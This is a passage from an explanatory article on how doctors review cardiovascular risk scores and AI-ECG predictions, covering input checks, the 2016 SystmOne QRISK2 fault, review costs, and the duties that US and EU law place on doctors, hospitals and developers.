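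More events among overridden patients, as in the HEART study, would show that the doctors had recognised higher risk, but not that acting on it helped. An emergency department could better judge whether overriding helps by comparing doctors. Patients don't choose who is on duty, so a doctor who admits 10% of low-scoring patients sees much the same mix as a colleague who admits 3%. If deaths and heart attacks are no rarer among all the first doctor's low-scoring patients, her extra admissions probably achieve little. Because there are so few events, the comparison would need many doctors over several years.

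Ten-year risk estimates take even longer to check. If doctors raise the estimates for 100 patients from 6% to 11% and treat them all with a drug that prevents a quarter of events, the clinic should expect about 8 events over ten years if the doctors are right and between 4 and 5 if the equation is right. Chance could easily hide that difference. With 2,000 such patients from many clinics, the expected numbers would be 165 and 90, far enough apart to show which estimate was better. In the meantime, a clinic can read the reasons for its last 50 overrides in an afternoon and count how many are based on a fact that the equation already includes.

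## What to check before acting on a score

Most record systems let a doctor accept a score with one click. If she does so without opening the patient's record, she cannot notice an error, and the patient gets the same treatment as if nobody had reviewed the score. Effective review is a human check that could detect an error and change what happens to the patient.

The reviewer needs enough knowledge to recognise an error, the information that would reveal it, time to look and the authority to change the outcome. More time doesn't make up for missing information or authority. A general practitioner who knows exactly what QRISK3 leaves out still can't catch a wrong smoking record if her screen shows only "12%". A doctor who receives a CaRi-Heart report is in a similar position, because the manufacturer's operators run the analysis elsewhere. A nurse may notice that a cholesterol result belongs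 to another patient but have no authority to stop the prescription.

Ngwu (2026) argues in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* that a hospital can oversee a tool only when someone has both the information and the authority to act once the tool's performance becomes unacceptable. He would delay introducing a tool if nobody knows who should receive its output, if staff could not act on an alert in time, or if the hospital lacks capacity for the confirming test. This is one surgeon's proposal and does not come from a trial, but the EAGLE and ALLEVIATE-HF trials show why it is sensible, since many of their alerts led to no scan or no treatment.

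### Every case, exceptions or a later audit

Suppose a practice calculates 1,000 scores a year, and 50 contain an error large enough to change the treatment advice. Its doctors could review every score, only the scores within 2 points of the 10% threshold, or a random sample at the end of the year. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that doctors find more errors when they spend longer on each score.

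| | Every score | Scores near the threshold | Random sample later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores reviewed | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Minutes per score | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total time | 33 hours | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| Errors among the scores reviewed | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Errors found | 30 | 20 | 5 |

Reviewing only the scores near the threshold finds two-thirds as many errors as reviewing every score, in half the time. However, if an error turns a 14% risk into 5%, the score looks ordinary and nobody reviews it. Reviewing every score would include these cases, but doctors who see mostly correct scores may soon stop looking closely.

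The audit finds the fewest errors, and does so after patients have started or missed treatment, but it is better at revealing a common cause. If one software fault causes 40 of the 50 errors, about four of the five errors in the sample will have that cause, and the practice can then correct all 40. A practice could reasonably combine an audit with a review of the scores near the threshold.

### Checking one patient's score

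The 58-year-old man with a QRISK3 score of 12% seems to suit the equation, since he is between 25 and 84 and has never had a heart attack or stroke, but he may have undetected kidney disease. NICE tells doctors not to use a risk tool if a person's estimated kidney filtration rate is below 60 (in ml per minute, adjusted for body size) or if their urine contains the protein albumin. Instead, it advises offering a statin to anyone with chronic kidney disease. If the man's last kidney test was five years ago, his doctor needs a new one before she relies on the 12%.

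She also has to check that the inputs are correct and current. Before a patient starts a statin, NICE asks the doctor to record smoking, alcohol intake, blood pressure, weight, blood fats, diabetes, and kidney and liver function. These checks are meant for safe prescribing, but they cover most of the QRISK3 inputs that change over time, so she can recalculate the score with little extra work. If the software used a blood pressure of 150 from 2023 and today's reading is 138, the score might fall to 11%. An unusual test result can also make the score less reliable. NICE warns that risk tools may underestimate risk when triglycerides, a type of blood fat, are between 4.5 and 9.9 mmol per litre.

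Drugs the man already takes can distort the estimate. If he started a statin two years ago, his cholesterol is lower than it would be without the drug, and so is his score. A score of 9% on treatment does not mean he can safely stop, because it might be 12% without the statin. NICE says tools may underestimate risk in people who take preventive drugs or have recently stopped smoking. A man who quit last month may count as a former smoker, even though his arteries have had little time to recover.

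The doctor can compare the 12% with NICE's treatment threshold because both are for the risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. The threshold doesn't apply to results from QRISK3-lifetime, a related tool that NICE suggests for people with a low ten-year score. Almost everyone's lifetime risk is higher than their ten-year risk, so a lifetime figure of 12% would be reassuring.

The clinician next checks for relevant facts that the equation omits. NICE says tools may underestimate risk in people who are being treated for HIV, take immunosuppressants, or have an inflammatory disease or severe mental illness. This warning covers risk tools in general, and a particular tool may already include some of these factors, as QRISK3 does with severe mental illness. If the equation omits a relevant fact, she can adjust the odds as described earlier or look for a test that would resolve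 the uncertainty.

American guidance makes more use of further tests. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* describes calculating the risk, personalising it with facts that PREVENT leaves out, and possibly reclassifying the patient after a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries. If the treatment decision is still uncertain, Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues (2026), in the full *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, recommend the scan for people with a PREVENT risk of 5% to just under 10% and for some with a lower risk. Any calcium is a reason to start treatment. A patient with no calcium who would rather avoid drugs can reasonably wait and have another scan in three to seven years, unless something else, such as smoking, puts them at higher risk.

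In a project that Blumenthal and colleagues describe, software looked for calcium in chest scans that patients had already had for other reasons, and the patients and their doctors then received the results. Of these patients, 51.2% got a statin prescription, compared with 6.9% under usual care. But scans that aren't designed for the heart can miss calcium in as many as 24% of the people who have it, so the guideline warns against using a result that shows no calcium as a reason to withhold treatment.

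### If the score is wrong, and what the patient wants

The man's doctor should also ask what would happen if she acted on a wrong score. According to the guideline, at a ten-year risk of about 3%, a statin prevents as many cardiovascular events as it causes cases of diabetes. According to a primary care commentary from EBSCO, about 150 people at this risk need treatment to prevent one event. If both are right, treating 150 people for ten years prevents one heart attack or stroke and causes one case of diabetes. Most people would accept that exchange, since a heart attack is usually worse than a diagnosis of diabetes, but nearly all of the 150 would take a daily tablet without benefit.

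EBSCO's figures imply that a statin prevents 22% of events. If the man's true risk is 12%, doctors need to treat about 38 people like him to prevent one event. If QRISK3 has overestimated his risk by a factor of two and the true figure is 6%, they need to treat about 76. A 6% risk would still be well above the 3% balance point, though the comparison is rough because the two countries' equations count slightly different events. The error would make treatment less worthwhile, but probably not harmful on balance. In a man with a score of 4%, the same twofold error would mean a true risk of 2%, which could remove the benefit.

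The patient may not want the drug even if every figure is correct. NICE asks doctors to find out what the patient already believes about their risk, explain the absolute benefits and harms over ten years, and check that the patient has understood. It also asks doctors to consider the patient's other illnesses and medicines, frailty and life expectancy. If the patient declines, the doctor should record the choice and tell them that they will need another assessment in future.

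NICE advises doctors not to rule out a statin just because a patient's QRISK3 score is under 10% if the patient has an informed preference for one or there is concern that the score is too low. For example, a woman with a score of 8% might learn that a statin would lower her risk to a little over 6% and decide that this is worth taking a daily tablet. Her doctor can prescribe it without disputing the score or departing from the guideline.

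The American guideline has a checklist for the same conversation. According to Guideline Central, doctors should explain risk in both absolute and relative terms, discuss possible harms and costs, and ask the patient to repeat what he has heard in his own words. EBSCO objects that the guideline spends much of its discussion on factors that support treatment and too little on helping patients decide. The criticism is partly fair, since most of the extra facts doctors look for can only raise the estimated risk. However, a calcium scan can support waiting. Blumenthal and colleagues also say that the patient's view matters most when predicted risk is close to 3%, because the expected benefit is then marginal.

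### The faulty calculator in SystmOne

A doctor could make all these checks and still miss a fault in the software. In spring 2016, general practices in England learned that the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, a record system made by TPP, had been giving some patients wrong scores since 2009.

The cause was how the system translated diagnoses. Record systems store each diagnosis as a short code, and QRISK2 used a different set of codes from SystmOne. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that some codes were missing before TPP added the calculator to SystmOne, and that errors in matching the two sets made the problem worse. For example, if the code for rheumatoid arthritis had no match, the calculator would treat a patient with the disease as not having it and give too low a score. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2016),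 said that the scores could be too high or too low.

According to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, pop-up messages had warned doctors for some months of possible inaccuracies in the risk calculator, but practices learned the size of the problem only on 29 April, when they received lists of patients. TPP disabled the calculator in May on the MHRA's instructions, and by 9 June the regulator had announced that the fault was fixed. TPP estimated that the fault had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

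The MHRA called the overall risk to patients low, and TPP said that most of the errors were too small to change treatment. Only a "handful" of patients would need to see their doctor because the error had moved them across a treatment threshold. But if a handful means three in each practice, about 7,800 people were on the wrong side of a threshold, and some could have gone without a statin for years.

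Pulse's *In full* reproduces NHS England's letter to practices. Doctors were to start with patients who were not on a statin and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more after recalculation. Next came untreated patients whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%. Patients already taking a statin who now scored below 10% were harder to advise, because the drug had lowered the cholesterol level used in the new score. NHS England suggested telling them that nobody knew what their score would be without treatment. These patients could then choose to continue, or to stop and have their risk calculated every year.

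### Errors a doctor can see and errors she can't

The fault affected scores only when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the boxes and typed in the details themselves got the right result. A doctor could have found a missing diagnosis by comparing the boxes with what she knew about the patient, but she had little reason to look, since automatic entry is meant to save her that work. The score itself would seldom have made her suspicious, because the average error was small.

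The fault also affected the searches that practices ran to find people at high risk. If a search left someone out because their score was too low, no doctor reviewed it.

Testing could have caught the problem before it affected any patient. TPP could have created a test patient for each diagnosis in QRISK2, calculated their scores in SystmOne and compared them with scores from the online version, which did not have the fault. A practice could also have compared how many patients had a diagnosis in their records with how many the calculator counted. If 3% had a recorded diagnosis of atrial fibrillation but the calculator counted it in only 2%, the scores would have been leaving out the diagnosis for a third of the patients who had it.

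| Error | Can a doctor notice it with one patient? | More reliable check |
|---|---|---|
| Current smoker recorded as a former smoker | Yes, by asking | Audit of recent scores |
| Diagnosis in the record but missing from the calculator | Yes, if the screen lists the inputs | Invented patients with known scores |
| Mistake in the equation's code | Only if the score is absurd | Comparison with a reference version |
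| Every risk twice as high as it should be | No | Follow-up of thousands of patients |
| High-risk patient missing from a search | No, because she never sees him | Comparison of the search with the full records |

The months of pop-up messages show that being able to stop a faulty tool matters as much as knowing about the fault. The warning was general, so doctors knew that some scores might be wrong but not which ones. They could have used the online calculator instead, but only TPP could switch off the faulty one for everyone. The MHRA said it would investigate whether the tool should have remained in use for so long. Ngwu recommends deciding before a tool goes into use who can restrict, pause or withdraw it, and what would trigger that decision, such as worsening calibration or missed cases. New software versions and changes to the tool's input data would prompt retesting.

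### How much review each action needs

Five minutes may be too long to check a score for one decision and far too short for another, depending on what the wrong action would be. Suppose 2% of scores would lead to a wrong action and a five-minute review catches half of these. Doctors would then prevent one wrong action for every 100 reviews, or a little over eight hours of work.

| | Starting a statin | Discharge from the emergency department | Invasive angiography |
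|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Weeks | Hours | Usually days or weeks |
| Can the doctor reverse it? | Yes, by stopping the drug | Only if the patient returns in time | No |
| Harm if the score is too high | Years of tablets with little benefit | An unnecessary night in hospital | A needless procedure, with a small risk of bleeding or stroke |
| Harm if the score is too low | A heart attack that the drug could have prevented | A heart attack at home | A severe narrowing that goes untreated |
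| Sensible review | Check the inputs and talk to the patient, then review again at follow-up | Full check before the patient leaves | Second reading of the scan, and a check that the result would change treatment |

If a doctor starts a statin because of an inflated score, she can correct the mistake at a later appointment, and the patient has probably come to little harm. Eight hours seems like a lot of time to spend preventing one such mistake, which is a reason to keep the check short and combine it with the tests and conversation that prescribing requires anyway.

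It is worth spending eight hours to prevent the discharge of someone who is having a heart attack. The review can't take long for each patient, because others are waiting and delay is dangerous for some of them. But the wait for the HEART Pathway's second troponin test gives the doctor time to retake the history and reassess the electrocardiogram. The doctor should do this before the patient leaves, because an audit next month would be too late to help that patient.

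Unless the patient is having a heart attack, angiography rarely has to happen the same day, and the doctor can't undo any injury it causes. Both are reasons for a slower, more thorough review. If software labels a stress scan abnormal and the cardiologist disagrees, a colleague can look at the images, or the patient can have a CT scan of the arteries first.

A clinic should also include some low scores in every audit, because a falsely low score can do more harm than unnecessary treatment, and that harm is harder to discover.

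### A statin without a doctor

Because a low-dose statin is fairly safe and easy to stop, some people may be able to start one without a doctor's review. The TACTiC trial tested this with a web program and 5 mg of rosuvastatin a day. AstraZeneca, which makes the drug, sponsored the trial. According to GoodRx, people entered basic information, such as their age and medical history, and the program displayed "OK to use", "Ask a doctor" or "Do not use".

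The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) reports that 1,196 people with a median age of 63 used the program, and that its decision was appropriate for more than 90% of them, judged against a clinician's assessment. Those who qualified could take the statin for six months. Cleveland Clinic (2024), which led the trial, reports that 98% of them used it correctly and that their LDL cholesterol fell by 35%. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024) adds that nobody had a serious adverse reaction to the drug.

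These results suggest that a doctor does not have to see every patient who starts a statin. A person at home knows whether he smokes and which medicines he takes, and his medical record is often less reliable on both. He has as much time as he likes and can decide not to buy the drug. The main thing he lacks is medical knowledge, which the program supplies. In difficult cases it answers "Ask a doctor," so doctors would review only those cases.

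In AstraZeneca's *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*, the program and the clinician agreed on just over 90% of participants, so they could have differed on more than 100 people. Wrongly accepting someone is the more serious error, because that person may take a drug that is unsafe for them, while someone wrongly turned away can still see a doctor. Only 4.1% of participants had limited literacy, so the trial provides little evidence about people who would find the questions hard to follow. It had a single group of participants, so there is no comparison with ordinary prescribing, and six months is too short to show whether users had fewer heart attacks.

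American regulators rejected earlier proposals to sell statins without a prescription. PACE-CME's *Web application aids consumers in self-assessment of statin eligibility* attributes this to concern that people would take the drugs when they were unnecessary or unsafe. The Food and Drug Administration has since adopted a rule that lets a company add a condition to non-prescription sales, such as passing a test in an app. HBW Insight's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step* notes that the company would first have to show that an ordinary label isn't enough for people to choose correctly. HBW Insight and GoodRx both describe approval only as a possibility, and it is unclear whether AstraZeneca had applied by 2026.

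### What review costs

Checking a tool's output can use up the time the tool saves. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted echocardiography analysis and reporting* (2026) considered four products that measure the heart on ultrasound scans and draft the report. NICE found too little evidence for the NHS to fund them and asked for research on how long staff take to review the software's findings.

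In interim results from a British study, EchoConfidence, one of the four products, took 3.2 seconds to analyse a scan, while two human readers took an average of 553 and 587 seconds. The 3.2 seconds covers only the software's part of the work. Clinical experts told NICE that appointments could become longer in some cases, because staff have to check the findings and sometimes correct them.

NICE's external assessors assumed that the software would shorten an appointment from 45 minutes to 36, so that a clinic could see 12 patients a day instead of 10. If the 36 minutes include no time for checking, a two-minute check per patient would cut the number who fit in the same 450-minute day to 11, and a five-minute check would cut it to 10. The assessors also estimated that EchoConfidence would save £3.14 per patient, mostly in staff time. If a minute of staff time costs £1, just over three minutes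 of checking would cancel that saving.

UA.News' *AI predicted risk of death from cardiac MRI more accurately than doctors* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that followed 27,382 British and American patients for an average of more than five years, during which 3,458 died. The software's measurements of ejection fraction from heart MRI scans were slightly better than the clinicians' at identifying patients with a higher risk of death. The software took two or three seconds per patient, compared with about 13 minutes for an expert in the research group's earlier work. It made errors in about 1% of patients, which gives an idea of how often such checks would find something.

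An expert who remeasured every scan would spend about 22 hours for each patient in whom she found an error. If the software shows the outline of the heart that it used, she could instead check whether the outline follows the heart's edge. This would take perhaps a minute per scan, or less than two hours per error found. The quicker check may also be safer. The software's measurements predicted deaths slightly better than the clinicians' did, so a doctor who replaced them with her own over small differences could make the prediction worse. She should look for gross mistakes, such as an outline around the wrong part of the heart.

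A conventional risk equation doesn't save comparable time, because doctors don't spend 13 minutes working out a ten-year risk by hand. If 200 patients a year score 10% or more, and the checks and conversation take 15 minutes per patient, a practice spends 50 hours a year on them. Doctors should spend much of this time anyway, since NICE asks them to allow enough of the consultation to explain the risk and answer questions. A practice short of doctors could have a nurse or pharmacist confirm the inputs beforehand, so the doctor can concentrate on what the equation omits and what the patient wants.

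## What the law asks of the reviewing doctor

Neither American nor European law specifies how long a doctor must spend checking a risk score. Most of the written duties fall on the company that makes the software and on the hospital or practice that uses it. The doctor's own duty comes mainly from negligence law, which courts apply only after a patient has been harmed.

Suppose a company sells a heart-risk product with two functions. The first uses a published equation (PREVENT in the United States, SCORE2 in the European Union) to calculate ten-year risk from the patient's record. The second is an AI-ECG model that estimates the risk of heart failure within five years. The law treats the two functions very differently, even if a doctor sees both results on the same screen.

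### The American exemption

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that supports doctors' decisions. In guidance reissued on 29 January, the FDA (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
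2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a blood pressure.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It is intended to let her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The PREVENT calculator easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder, because the FDA classes as a device software that gives a "specific" preventive, diagnostic or treatment output. In its 2022 guidance, the agency put a risk score for a particular disease in that category. In the 2026 version, it says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A company can therefore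 probably sell a PREVENT calculator without FDA review, although the guidance is not binding and the agency could change its policy.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the company describe the inputs, how it developed the tool and how well the tool performed in validation studies. The output should also show the doctor any missing or unexpected values for the patient. A screen that showed only "12%" would probably not meet the condition. The FDA's example is a mammography tool that remains a device partly because doctors cannot tell which information it took from the record.

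The AI-ECG model fails the first condition because it analyses a waveform. This makes it a device however good its explanations are, so the company needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The condition applies whether or not software uses machine learning, so conventional software that detects an irregular rhythm from the trace is also a device. A machine-learning model could qualify for the exemption if it used only diagnoses and laboratory results.

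Urgency matters too, as the FDA's examples show.

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from routine risk factors | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
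| Predicts hospital admission for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate | Regulates it as a device |
| Uses reported electrocardiogram changes and cardiac enzyme results to identify possible heart attacks | Regulates it as a device |

The last example suggests that software that calculates the HEART score in an emergency department would be a device, even if a doctor had read the electrocardiogram herself. The FDA's reason is that automation bias increases when a doctor must act urgently and has too little time to consider other information.

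Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not seek public comment first. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics had complained that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The change is substantial for makers of risk calculators, because the FDA no longer enforces the device rules against software just for producing a single score.

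The exemption depends on what the company intends and discloses. It doesn't require doctors to review anything, or the company to show that they do. The junior doctors in Brno had the whole trace in front of them and still accepted many wrong diagnoses. A doctor also won't learn from a validation study that the equation overestimates risk in her own town. The fourth condition therefore protects reasonably well against a wrong input but does little against poor calibration.

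### Discrimination through a risk tool

A separate American rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies to the hospital or practice whether or not the FDA regulates the software. Issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, it forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The hospital or practice must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

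Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* (2024) explains that the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, and applies to health programmes that receive federal money, including Medicare Part B. A doctor who runs her own practice and treats Medicare patients may therefore have duties under the rule herself. The duty to identify and reduce risks took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

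PREVENT uses age and sex, though not race, so the hospital has to identify it. Using age and sex doesn't make the equation unlawful. Older people have more heart attacks, and Crowell & Moring note that the rule is meant to prevent discriminatory use of such tools, not to stop hospitals using them. A reasonable effort might be to compare predictions with outcomes. If the equation predicted 60 events among 1,000 women and 90 occurred, while its predictions for men were accurate, the hospital would be undertreating women and should have the equation recalibrated.

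The AI-ECG model is a less obvious case because its only input may be the electrocardiogram trace. The trace does not directly measure sex or age, although researchers have trained models to estimate both from it. The duty to identify tools by their inputs might not apply, but the general ban on discrimination would.

The rule's legal status changed twice within a year, but its text stayed the same. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 rules that concerned gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include 92.210. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says it will keep enforcing the rest.

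In July 2026, HHS (2026) ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it to. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately, without a comment period. The Section 1557 rules incorporate the department's Title VI regulations, so a complaint that a risk tool unintentionally harms Black patients is probably now weaker. Title VI does not cover age or sex, the two characteristics that PREVENT uses. How far the change limits 92.210 itself is unsettled.

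Hospitals will also find it harder to learn what is in a tool. A 2024 federal rule made developers of certified record systems disclose information about the predictive tools they supplied. A new rule, effective 28 December 2026, removes these disclosure requirements and the requirement to manage the tools' risks, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that developers may still have duties under their contracts, FDA requirements and discrimination law. A hospital that wants to know a tool's inputs and validation results should therefore make their disclosure a term of the contract.

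### Human oversight in the European AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The AI-ECG model is high-risk because it is AI in a medical device that an outside body must approve before sale. The SCORE2 calculator is probably not AI under the Act, since it applies a fixed, published formula, although it can still be a medical device.

Article 14 requires the company to design the AI-ECG model so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also expressly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The design must enable the person to remain aware of this possible tendency, particularly when the system gives recommendations for a human decision.

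Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that lets a doctor reject a result but gives her no time to review it would have difficulty showing that it had supported her. The hospital must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose.

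Neither article applies to the AI-ECG model yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing most of the Act's direct duties from medical devices, so the requirements could change again before they apply.

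Article 14 would leave a gap in oversight even when in force. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled doctors although they had been trained in AI. The power to reverse a prediction is also of limited use when the doctor cannot see the pattern it is based on.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law already applies to both the equation and the AI-ECG model. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. European regulators count human involvement only if it is meaningful, so a doctor's signature would not by itself take a heart-risk score outside this rule. They require the reviewer to be competent and to have the authority to change the decision.

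The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent this score to a bank, which refused the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, although SCHUFA had argued that the bank made the decision. According to the evidence, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was low.

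van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, applies the judgment to medicine. She concludes that it favours a broad reading of Article 22, but that the answer for software that assists a doctor depends on how much weight the doctor gives it. Automation bias makes it doubtful that her involvement is always meaningful. On the other hand, doctors do not follow software blindly, and van Kolfschooten expects courts to decide case by case.

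Studies of heart tools suggest that many would not meet the SCHUFA test. In the EAGLE trial, only about half of the patients with a positive AI-ECG result had an ultrasound scan, and in the British CaRi-Heart study the report changed the plan for 45% of patients. Neither figure is close to "almost all". A statin also requires the patient's agreement, so even a doctor who always recommends one above a threshold does not decide alone whether the patient takes it.

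Routine acceptance could still meet the test in some clinics. Suppose doctors follow the score for 980 of 1,000 patients, and the computer's log shows they seldom open the record. A court could reasonably find that the score decides who gets treatment. The acceptance rate alone should not be enough, because doctors who check every input of an accurate equation might also follow it 98% of the time. The court should also consider whether the doctors made such checks, and a record of them would be the best evidence.

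The case for applying Article 22 may be strongest when a practice's software searches the records for people to invite. No doctor reviews the patients it leaves out, so their exclusion is fully automated. A patient left out because of a wrongly low score would still have to show that missing the invitation affected him significantly, which is easier to argue if his true risk is 20% than if it is just over the 10% threshold.

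Article 22 allows solely automated decisions based on health data mainly when the patient explicitly consents or when a law that serves a substantial public interest permits them, with suitable safeguards in either case. A patient who consents can still ask for human intervention, give his view and contest the result. In a 2025 case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. For a SCORE2 result, that could mean telling the patient which inputs raised his score and how a different blood pressure would have changed it.

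Van Kolfschooten doubts that human intervention always helps. A doctor brought in at the end may be no better at recognising a biased model than the doctors in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, and that doctor's approval could make a bad decision look legitimate. The patient gets a human review of the decision but has no right to have a human make it from the start.

### Following a wrong score and rejecting a right one

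A patient who sues his doctor for negligence generally has to prove that she fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused his injury. A wrong risk score is not enough to prove negligence. Following the score is normally reasonable if the guideline recommends the equation, the patient belongs to the population the equation is meant for, and the inputs are correct, even if the equation later turns out to be badly calibrated. The patient has a much better claim if the doctor accepted a score that listed him as a non-smoker when she had evidence in front of her that he smoked.

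A doctor who rejects a correct risk score is judged in a similar way, by whether a competent doctor could have rejected it for the same reasons. Rejecting it on a hunch because the patient looks healthy would be hard to defend, particularly if she should have discussed treatment under the guideline and didn't.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argue that American law makes it safest for doctors to provide standard care, whatever the software advises. This gives doctors an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. A guideline makes the conventional PREVENT equations part of standard care, so a doctor who ignores them takes some legal risk. Few guidelines recommend treating someone because of an AI-ECG forecast, so a doctor who starts a drug on that basis alone has less legal protection if the drug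 harms the patient.

Two experiments have tested how ordinary people might judge doctors who receive AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or non-standard care. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not improve their judgement of her by a comparable amount.

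In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 American adults acted as jurors. In one version, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were about 65%, 64% and 79%. Rejecting a correct AI warning therefore raised the share siding with the patient by 14 to 17 percentage points compared with having no AI. When the AI had also missed the problem, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

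These jurors read short scenarios without hearing lawyers or deliberating, and both conditions were visible on a scan. The results probably apply best to a doctor who dismisses an AI-ECG warning of a weak heart that an ultrasound would have confirmed. They could lead her to order a scan after every alert, even when she has good reason to think it is false.

### Why ten-year forecasts seldom lead to a successful claim

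With a long-term forecast, causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose a man's true ten-year risk is 12%, but his doctor overlooks an input error that lowers his score to 6%. He therefore gets no statin, and four years later he has a heart attack. If statins prevent a quarter of such events, there is about a 25% chance that one would have prevented his.

Courts usually ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and a 25% chance is well below that standard. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), Britain's highest court refused to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of recovery from cancer, but some American states allow such claims. If the heart attack cost the man $400,000 and a court awarded damages in proportion to the 25% chance he lost, he would receive $100,000.

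A doctor faces a greater legal risk when reviewing an urgent heart-risk score in an emergency department than when reviewing a ten-year score. If she sends home a man who is having a heart attack, a lawsuit would concern one day's events instead of a decade's, and prompt treatment would often have prevented much of the damage. Negligence law thus gives doctors a stronger incentive to check urgent scores, though errors in ten-year scores can affect many more people.

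Past court decisions are too few and their facts too varied for a doctor to know how a court would treat an AI-ECG forecast. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Mello and Guha found 51 American decisions about injuries involving software, most of it conventional. Some concerned doctors who had followed faulty output or ignored correct output, while others concerned hospitals and manufacturers.

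### Hospitals and developers

A hospital can be liable for its own negligence and for that of the doctors it employs. It chooses the tool, installs updates, decides where alerts go and sets the number of patients each doctor sees. If the hospital knew a calculator was giving wrong scores and left it running, a patient could reasonably blame the hospital more than the doctor who read the score.

Suing the developer is harder in the United States. Courts disagree on whether software counts as a product under product liability law, and a manufacturer can often argue that it only had to warn the doctor adequately. Still, in *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim against a maker of medical record software over the design of a screen for ordering patient monitoring. Mello and Guha also warn that a developer's contract may shift liability to the hospital, which should negotiate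 those terms before buying the tool.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by defective software can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. This should help someone harmed by a coding error in an AI-ECG model, but probably not the man who had a 25% chance of avoiding his heart attack, because he would still have to show that a causal link was likely.

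### Should the doctor answer for the decision?

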